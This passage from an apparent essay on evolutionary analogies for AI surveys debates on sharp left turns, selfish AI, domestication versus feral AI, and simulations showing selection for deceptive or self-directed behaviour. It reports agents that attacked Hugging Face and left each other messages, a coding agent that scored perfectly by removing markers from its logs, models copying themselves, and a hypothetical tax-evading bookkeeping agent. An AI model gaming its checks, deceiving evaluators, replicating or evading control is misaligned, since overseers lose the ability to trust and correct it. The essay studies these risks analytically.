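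He suggests that the change was the start of a second evolutionary process, in which ideas and practices spread, varied and competed. This process works only if each idea produces, on average, more than one new copy before it disappears. If a practice starts with 100 copies and each leaves 0.9 new copies on average, about 12 remain after twenty rounds of copying, compared with about 670 if each leaves 1.1. A small, gradual improvement in how well brains copy one another could therefore have had a sudden and enormous effect.

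Modern children are very good at absorbing knowledge, but they come from some ten thousand generations that lived with culture and adapted to it, so we can't tell from them what changed first. Kulveit makes the same point with dogs. Chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but nobody thinks their ancestors became dogs because they were already unusually harmless.

Readers of his post disagree about when the jump happened. One says that Neanderthal stone tools stayed the same for half a million years, while the technology of *Homo sapiens* accelerated from the start. Archaeologists do find changes in Neanderthal toolmaking, so this is at least overstated. Another thinks that early *Homo sapiens* had only a moderate advantage over its relatives, and that the jump came with farming, about 12,000 years ago. If that reader is right, people had roughly modern brains for most of 300,000 years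 before their abilities grew rapidly. This would support Pope's view that accumulated knowledge mattered more than any sudden change in the brain, but it would also make the slow start of that accumulation harder to explain.

Kulveit also argues that AI does have the bottleneck. GPT-4 retains nothing new after a conversation ends, so most of what a deployed model works out is lost, just as what an animal without culture learns is lost when it dies.

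The gain from fixing this is probably smaller than it was for humans. Companies use a lot of computing power to run their models, but nowhere near billions of times what they use to train them. Still, the problem is an exception to Pope's claim that AI developers throw little away. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already found one way around it by leaving each other messages.

### Learning without a teacher

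Steven Byrnes thinks the human example matters for a different reason. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he describes autonomous learning, the ability to keep building new knowledge that nobody else supplies. Humanity went from stone tools to nuclear physics this way, whereas language models have mostly learned from what people had already worked out. In an earlier comment on Pope's essay, which Mowshowitz reports, Byrnes said that humans and AlphaZero could learn autonomously but the language models of the time couldn't. He expected future AI to be able to do so too.

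This argument avoids much of Pope's criticism because it doesn't require evolution and training to work alike. It requires only that people have an ability that AI systems lack and could acquire. If AI systems did acquire it, what we know about models that learn from human text might no longer apply to them. For example, much of the training that makes a model behave well relies on associations in that text, and a system that developed its own ideas for years could move far from those associations.

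Pope answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that autonomous learning works only where a system can judge results better than it can produce them. A Go program can generate many games, see which player won, and learn from the winner. Computers can also check mathematical proofs and test programs. No similar check can quickly tell a good scientific theory or business plan from a bad one, so progress there should be slower. Mowshowitz thinks what matters is whether a system can tell good results from bad at all, even if judging them is no easier than producing them.

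People learned to do science by running experiments and arguing about them, without a referee to give quick answers, so the lack of one doesn't rule out autonomous learning, though it does limit the speed. An AI system would have to wait as long as a farmer for a crop that takes three months to grow, but it could tend many fields at once.

### The record since 2024

We can compare these predictions with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The best score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. It rose about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so the faster pace has continued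 but not clearly increased.

This record gives Pope's view some support. Progress almost doubled in speed at roughly the time companies were turning to reinforcement learning for long reasoning, then stayed fairly steady. There was no change close to a factor of 100,000. His view should lose support if models made a large, general gain in ability without a matching increase in computation, better methods or new kinds of training data, especially if methods for keeping them well behaved stopped working at the same time.

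Soares would not have expected the index to show much yet. The turn he predicts comes when a system becomes general enough, and he would also expect a smooth line until then. This makes his view hard to test in advance, which is a weakness, but it doesn't make the view false. When each copy of a successful practice leaves 1.1 copies, the increase also looks gradual at first, and someone watching only the first few rounds might dismiss it.

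The index can't settle the question in any case. Its units are arbitrary, so 15 points may not represent the same amount of progress at 130 as at 160. It also measures what a finished model can do on set problems, so if a model gained the ability to learn on its own for months, a test that takes an afternoon might barely show it.

A better test of Byrnes's claim would be to give a group of AI systems a field they know little about, cut them off from new human work, and see whether they are still making discoveries after a year. Steady progress in a field without quick, reliable answers would be strong evidence that they can do what humanity did. If they made no progress until people stepped in, Pope's expectation that abilities follow the training data would seem more plausible. On Kulveit's view, the important sign would be useful methods starting to spread and improve among AI systems without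 people choosing which ones to keep.

Christiano proposed another measure, based on economic growth, which counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, while the world economy usually grows by about 3 per cent. Even a slow takeoff, by this standard, would be faster than any growth in recorded history. Mowshowitz and Pope could therefore agree on every number in such a takeoff and still disagree about whether to call it sharp.

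## Selection among AI models: breeding, markets and uncontrolled copying

If useful methods began to spread among AI systems without people choosing which ones to keep, natural selection would be acting on things that people had designed. A milder form of selection already happens among finished models, because developers build on some and abandon others. Some researchers expect this competition to produce selfish machines, while others think it is more like dog breeding, in which people choose which animals reproduce.

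### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes the best-known argument that selection will favor selfish AI systems. He argues that competing systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, since they differ, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into their successors. He also argues that companies and armed forces that let AI agents act without waiting for human approval will tend to beat those that don't. Agents may therefore gain independence even if most of the people involved would rather go slower.

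Suppose two firms sell bookkeeping agents, and one firm's agent hides income in ways that tax inspectors rarely notice. That firm's customers pay less tax, so its agent sells better, and the firm builds its next agent from the same weights. Nobody asked for a dishonest agent, and the agent needn't want anything. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI's traits spread at people's expense, whatever goes on inside the AI.

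Natural selection has also produced altruism in animals, mostly towards relatives, who share their genes, or towards others likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either kind would protect people from AI systems far more capable than today's. Such systems would have more in common with each other than with us, and we would have little to offer them in return. They could also go through many generations within one human generation.

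But the dishonest bookkeeper spreads only because inspectors rarely catch it. If they usually caught it, its customers would pay fines and switch to the honest agent. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they don't determine which agent will spread. That depends on what buyers and regulators reward and how much they can see.

### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are a low bar. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), in which a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Four of them are:

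- Fidelity: offspring resemble their parents closely, but with occasional changes.
- Smoothness: a small change in a trait makes a small difference to success, so a population can improve step by step.
- Dependence on intrinsic features: individuals succeed because of their own traits, not because of luck or location.
- Reproductive specialisation: some parts of an organism, such as eggs and sperm, reproduce on behalf of the rest.

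Wolves score highly on all four. A wolf's cells also copy themselves, but they are a marginal case because how often a cell divides depends largely on where it is in the body. Most computer viruses are also marginal cases, because they copy themselves without changing.

AI models look marginal in some respects too. A human child has about 70 new mutations, but a copy of a model's weights normally has none, so new variation among models has to come from somewhere else. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear where. At present it comes mainly from developers, who often know roughly what they want a change to do.

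Lineages of models also mix. A wolf gets its genes from two parents, but a new model may take its starting weights from one model, a training method from a rival company and practice examples from a third source. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection becomes weaker when lineages mix this much. That seems right for whole models, because a lineage can lose all its users while its best ideas spread to other lineages. It is less convincing for single traits, since gene swapping between species of bacteria, for example, has helped antibiotic resistance spread.

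### Two million models

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg looked for inheritance and mutation among real models. They studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reconstructed family trees, using the fact that developers who upload a fine-tuned model often name the one they started from. They then compared models by their documentation and labels such as the licence and the languages covered.

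Models from the same family resembled each other, as inheritance would predict. However, siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) tended to be more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If two children each change 5 of 100 traits at random, each differs from its parent in 5 traits and from its sibling in about 10. The observed pattern is possible only if siblings tend to change in the same ways.

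Some of these shared changes were surprising. Licences shifted from restrictive commercial ones towards more open ones, often in breach of the parent model's terms. Multilingual models had descendants labelled only for English. Documentation got shorter and relied more on templates.

The study supports Boudry and Friederich's point that people direct the changes. But presumably nobody planned the drift towards thin documentation, so thousands of people making separate choices can still change a population in ways none of them intended. The labels don't record how models behave, so the study can't show whether dishonest models leave more descendants than honest ones.

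### Tame foxes

Boudry and Friederich propose domestication as a better comparison for AI than evolution in the wild, because people who control reproduction can choose docile animals.

A fox-breeding experiment shows how well this can work. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms in Siberia, and Lyudmila Trut continued the work after his death. The experimenters offered each young fox food while trying to stroke it, and bred only from the tamest, usually about a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males. They gave the foxes little human contact so that any tameness would come from inheritance rather than training. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups sought out people, whined for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs, and after forty years 70 to 80 per cent did.

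Most of the foxes left no offspring, so their competition to reproduce was as intense as any wild animal's, but the gentlest foxes won. The same institute bred a second line for aggression, and those foxes became fiercer. Strong selection therefore doesn't by itself produce aggression.

Many of the tame foxes also had floppy ears or patches of white fur, though nobody had selected for these traits. In 2019, Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the original foxes came from Canadian farm stock, in which breeders had already favoured tameness and some foxes already had spotted coats. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than people once thought about the by-products of selecting for tameness, and about how fast tameness can evolve in wild animals.

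The fox experiment also provides little evidence about what happens when animals can influence their own breeding. The foxes lived in cages, and the experimenters would have controlled their reproduction however fierce the animals were. The comparison with AI holds only while people can control which models are copied.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the journal PNAS that AI may soon evolve outside human control. *Evolvable AI*, whose abstract is reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two kinds of selection. In breeder scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios an open environment determines what succeeds and human control erodes. The researchers write that selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism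 and deception, even in very simple systems.

One example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Small programs copied themselves inside a simulated computer and competed for memory and processing time. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Soon parasites of about 45 instructions appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Resistant hosts followed, and then programs that exploited the parasites. Parasitism evolved without Ray rewarding it, because shorter programs took less time to copy.

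Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the distinction, which is close to the one he and Friederich had drawn between domestication and "going feral". He published a condensed version in PNAS as *Domesticated, Not Feral*. He and Müller's group disagree mostly about how close today's AI is to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites itself, is slowly getting closer to one. Boudry correctly answers that people wrote the tests that determine which agents reproduce.

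Müller and colleagues' most important objection is that AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AI systems escape. Breeders of cattle and crops chose traits such as milk or large ears of grain, which didn't help a cow or a maize plant escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that selection for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape control.

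Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs are no harder to control than before. This shows that an ability can grow without a drive to escape, but it is weaker evidence about systems that work outside a game. A chess program can only choose moves, however strong it is, whereas a coding agent that can run commands might be able to copy files or open network connections. Better skills increase what such an agent could do if it had a reason to, and that reason might come from its task, through instrumental convergence, rather than from an evolved drive.

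They also disagree about who does the selecting. Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can modify a model whose weights are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, platforms may favour versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacks. Boudry compares this to the many farmers and dog owners who shaped breeds without a central plan. He argues that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. He also argues that a model bred for crime is still a product of breeding, and that its harm comes from the breeder's intentions.

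The distinction affects what governments can do, because they can prosecute a criminal but not an ecosystem. Still, the Hugging Face family trees show that many people choosing separately can push a population of models in the same direction. If most users like flattery, differences in their other tastes won't stop models from becoming more flattering.

### When control is imperfect

Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control tends to undermine itself by selecting for copies that evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose AI copies are spreading without permission, and each search removes 99 per cent of the ordinary ones but only 90 per cent of those with a trait that helps them hide. If one copy in a thousand starts with the trait, each search multiplies the ratio of copies with it to copies without it by ten, and after three searches about half of the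 survivors have it.

The three searches also leave only about two in a million of the original copies. The trait becomes a problem only if the survivors pass it on and copy themselves quickly enough between searches to replace the losses. Imperfect control is therefore dangerous mainly once uncontrolled reproduction has begun.

Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, and he expects some to appear eventually, either by accident or because somebody releases it. He doubts that it would end the world, because computer viruses and antivirus programs have competed for decades without catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects people to use well-behaved AI to hunt down feral AI.

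The comparison with parasites is reassuring only about AI that depends on us. A parasite that kills every host dies too, but a competitor that doesn't depend on its victims can survive without them. Boudry acknowledges the best-known exception, our own ancestors, who helped exterminate many large animals. He answers that those animals were far less intelligent than people, while feral AI would face domesticated AI.

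In their reply in PNAS, Müller and colleagues argued that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, because nobody will understand how they work inside. Boudry agrees but points out that dog breeders have always worked this way. Müller and colleagues also appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid a technology that might do catastrophic harm until they know it is safe. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power kept coal plants running and led to deaths from air pollution. However, he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, the measure that would matter most in practice.

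### A market that evolved bad arithmetic

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao dispute a premise of this debate in their 2026 paper in Philosophy of Science, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. Some of Müller and colleagues' own material supports the claim in that title. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes how infected mammals behave to its own advantage. An efficient replicator could also harm people just by using up resources they need.

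*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. Its experiment used a population of 20 agents that all ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers, such as the difference between two products, and earned 100 units for any answer.

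In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost 1 unit. Each bankrupt agent was replaced by a new one, which got a reworded version of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors. The model that did the rewording had no information about the market. A third group had no payments, and two randomly chosen agents were replaced each round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

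| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the second market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. One that wrote 160 lasted about 17 rounds. Selection therefore favoured prompts that told the model to skip its working, such as "You are a silent calculator", even though the model usually got the sum wrong without it. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

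Wrong answers spread even though nobody had rewarded them, because brevity and error were correlated, just as selection for long legs made the wolves heavier in the example of Lande's equation. The agents couldn't have been scheming, since they didn't know the rules, got no feedback and had no memory.

In the control group, which had no selection, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though with ten runs this could be chance. If it wasn't, random rewording tends to produce prompts that ask for more careful work, and only part of the improvement in the first market came from selection. The collapse in the second market is better evidence of selection's effect because it went against that tendency.

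Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the result matters more for work they can't easily check, such as legal research or medical summaries, where a cheap answer may look as good as a correct one. The experiment was also closer to breeding than to an ecosystem, because the experimenters wrote the payment rules and the procedure that replaced bankrupt agents. Even with this control over reproduction, they got a trait that nobody wanted.

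### Selecting models by alignment tests

Developers could try to avoid such surprises by testing for good behaviour directly and building only on models that pass. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explores what this might do over many generations. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs" rather than a neural network. Every belief has two numbers, one for how good it looks on an alignment test and one for how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more copies.

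The results depend mainly on how closely the two numbers agree. If they are unrelated, a quarter of all possible beliefs are deceptive at the start. In Eicher's simplest simulation, selection raised the share to about 35 per cent. It removed beliefs that looked bad, whether or not they did harm, so beliefs that looked good but did harm made up a larger share of those left. When the two numbers agreed perfectly, no deceptive beliefs survived.

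In a later version, most beliefs came from clusters that looked good on the test. Deceptive beliefs made up 32 per cent of the total at the end, even when the deceptive cluster supplied only a tenth of the beliefs at the start. This probably overstates the increase, because the neutral cluster also contained some beliefs that looked good but did slight harm.

Eicher then compared several remedies. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' average true value. Making the evaluators steadily better at telling good beliefs from harmful ones reduced deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Combining both with mutation worked best. It reduced deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points, raised true value and left test scores about the same.

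Mutation probably helped because it kept supplying new beliefs that better tests could select, but Eicher didn't try the measures in pairs, so this isn't certain. The simulated evaluators also improved automatically when one number in the program changed, whereas real evaluators have the difficult task of finding out which good-looking behaviour does harm.

### AI systems that design their successors

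All of this assumes that variation arises by chance or from people. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers a future in which AI systems design the next generation. Humans still decide how much computing power each system's descendants get, and Harris calls this amount the system's fitness.

Mutations in DNA are mostly small and can reverse, so biologists picture a population wandering over a landscape. An AI might design a successor quite unlike itself, whose descendants never return to the original design. Harris therefore uses a branching tree of programs instead. Average fitness doesn't have to rise along this tree, because the mathematics allows programs to design worse successors.

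The program that multiplies fastest now may not have the most descendants in the long run. Suppose program A triples its numbers once, but its descendants only replace themselves, while program B's line grows by half in every generation. After one generation A's line is twice as large as B's (3 against 1.5), but by the third generation B's line is larger (3.4 against 3). Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. A developer who picks the best model of each generation could therefore miss the one with the best descendants.

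Fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, roughly one whose descendants stay the same. But the fittest AIs may not be good for people. If an AI's fitness depends on both real ability and deceiving evaluators, selection favours systems that are able and deceptive. For example, an AI that gets 8 points for real work and 3 for misleading evaluators beats one that gets 9 for real work alone.

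Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined computing tasks instead of relying on human judgment. This would remove one opportunity for deception, but an objective test can still measure the wrong thing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, an agent got a perfect score on an automatic test by removing markers from its logs. Harris's model also leaves out how AI systems might communicate with each other or change their strategy in response to people.

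### When helping people pays

Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when natural selection would bear him out. In their model, each copy of an AI either does something useful for people or spends all its resources on making more copies. They call the first kind of behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. People reward copies with extra resources, but sometimes reward the wrong ones. Selection favours fully aligned behaviour if:

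rB ≥ c

- The cost, c, is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping people.
- The reward, B, is the extra amount it gets if people reward it, as a fraction of what it would normally have for copying.
- The targeting coefficient, r, measures how well people aim their rewards. If they reward an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, then r = 2s − 1. It is 1 when people never make mistakes and 0 when they reward both kinds equally.

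Suppose a copying-only AI would produce 100 copies without rewards. Helping reduces that number by 10, and a reward adds 20. If people reward aligned copies 80 per cent of the time and self-directed ones 20 per cent of the time, r is 0.6 and rB is 0.12, which is more than the 0.10 lost by helping. An aligned AI then produces 100 − 10 + 16 = 106 copies and a self-directed one 100 + 4 = 104. If people's accuracy drops to 70 per cent, rB falls to 0.08, and the aligned AI produces 104 copies and the self-directed one 106.

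The formula resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping a relative spreads if relatedness times the benefit to the relative exceeds the cost to the helper. Here, how accurately benefits are directed to AIs that help takes the place of relatedness. General benefits to humanity don't count, because an AI that never helps also gains from living among healthier and richer people.

### Insurance against shared failures

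Alignment can partly survive even when rB is less than c. Copies of one AI share weights and infrastructure, so one fault or power failure can stop them all. If people then restore mainly the copies that helped people, a lineage that sometimes helps is more likely to recover. Helping puts the lineage at a small disadvantage in normal times but benefits it greatly after a disaster.

Suppose such a failure happens in 2 per cent of generations, helping costs 10 per cent, and people offer no other reward. If they never make a mistake and the AI can't restore itself, selection favours helping 20 per cent of the time (0.02 divided by 0.10). Two changes can remove even this:

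- If people aim their help correctly less than about 86 per cent of the time, selection favours no helping at all.
- The same happens if the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can restore it, however well people aim.

Growth alone can have a similar effect. If the AI can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, selection favours helping about 10 per cent of the time. If the number of copies then doubles while the total amount of human help stays the same, each copy gets half as much help, and selection favours helping less than 1 per cent of the time.

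People may also stop choosing AI systems carefully. Checking which systems deserve support takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. Harsh penalties are not a simple solution, because when evaluation is imperfect, they can reward looking aligned or evading control. Even when control establishes alignment, that alignment can erode after the controls end.

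These results describe equations that Lo and Zhao haven't fitted to data. They also assume that people reward helpful behaviour at least as often as harmful behaviour, which isn't always true in real markets. The customers of the dishonest bookkeeping agent, for example, reward it because it cheats everyone else. For that kind of harm, r would be negative, and larger rewards would make things worse.

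### What already holds, and what doesn't

AI models already vary, inherit traits from earlier models and succeed unequally, as the family trees on Hugging Face show. So in a loose sense, they are already under selection. The other requirements of an ecosystem are mostly missing, though some are closer to being met than others.

In 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open models, when given suitable tools and access to their own files, could start a separate working copy of themselves without human help. One succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. However, Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that exact copying brings no variation, so a model that copies its own file perfectly doesn't evolve. Selection could still favour the best of the existing versions, but it would then run out of variation unless people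 kept releasing new ones.

Hintze also tested toy language models that reproduced imperfectly, and they evolved and adapted to narrow niches. But selection tends to favour accurate copying, and a language model, unlike any organism, can eventually reproduce without any errors. Its line would then stop adapting. Hintze judges that large models don't yet have the resources to reproduce by teaching successors, and that the computing power they need would make secret spreading easy to notice. Cheaper hardware could remove both obstacles.

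Prompts and working methods are much easier to copy and alter than weights. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face took assignments from other agents, so methods passed between AI systems without people choosing them. But the agents came from a test that OpenAI was running and could stop.

AI systems are furthest from meeting the condition of independent resources. They run on chips and electricity that people pay for, maintain and can switch off. Nobody has yet reported a line of AI systems that obtains its own computing power, copies itself with changes and survives people's attempts to remove it. In Lo and Zhao's terms, AI today has little ability to restore itself, which favours alignment, but it is more doubtful that people's rewards are accurate.

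Müller and colleagues call for complete central control over reproduction, which doesn't exist either. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can copy and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. People still do the selecting, but there are many of them and they want different things.

An AI that escaped would at least start with the traits people had given it. One of Boudry's readers points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. How long such traits would last in a feral AI would depend on how quickly it reproduced and whether friendliness still helped it get electricity.
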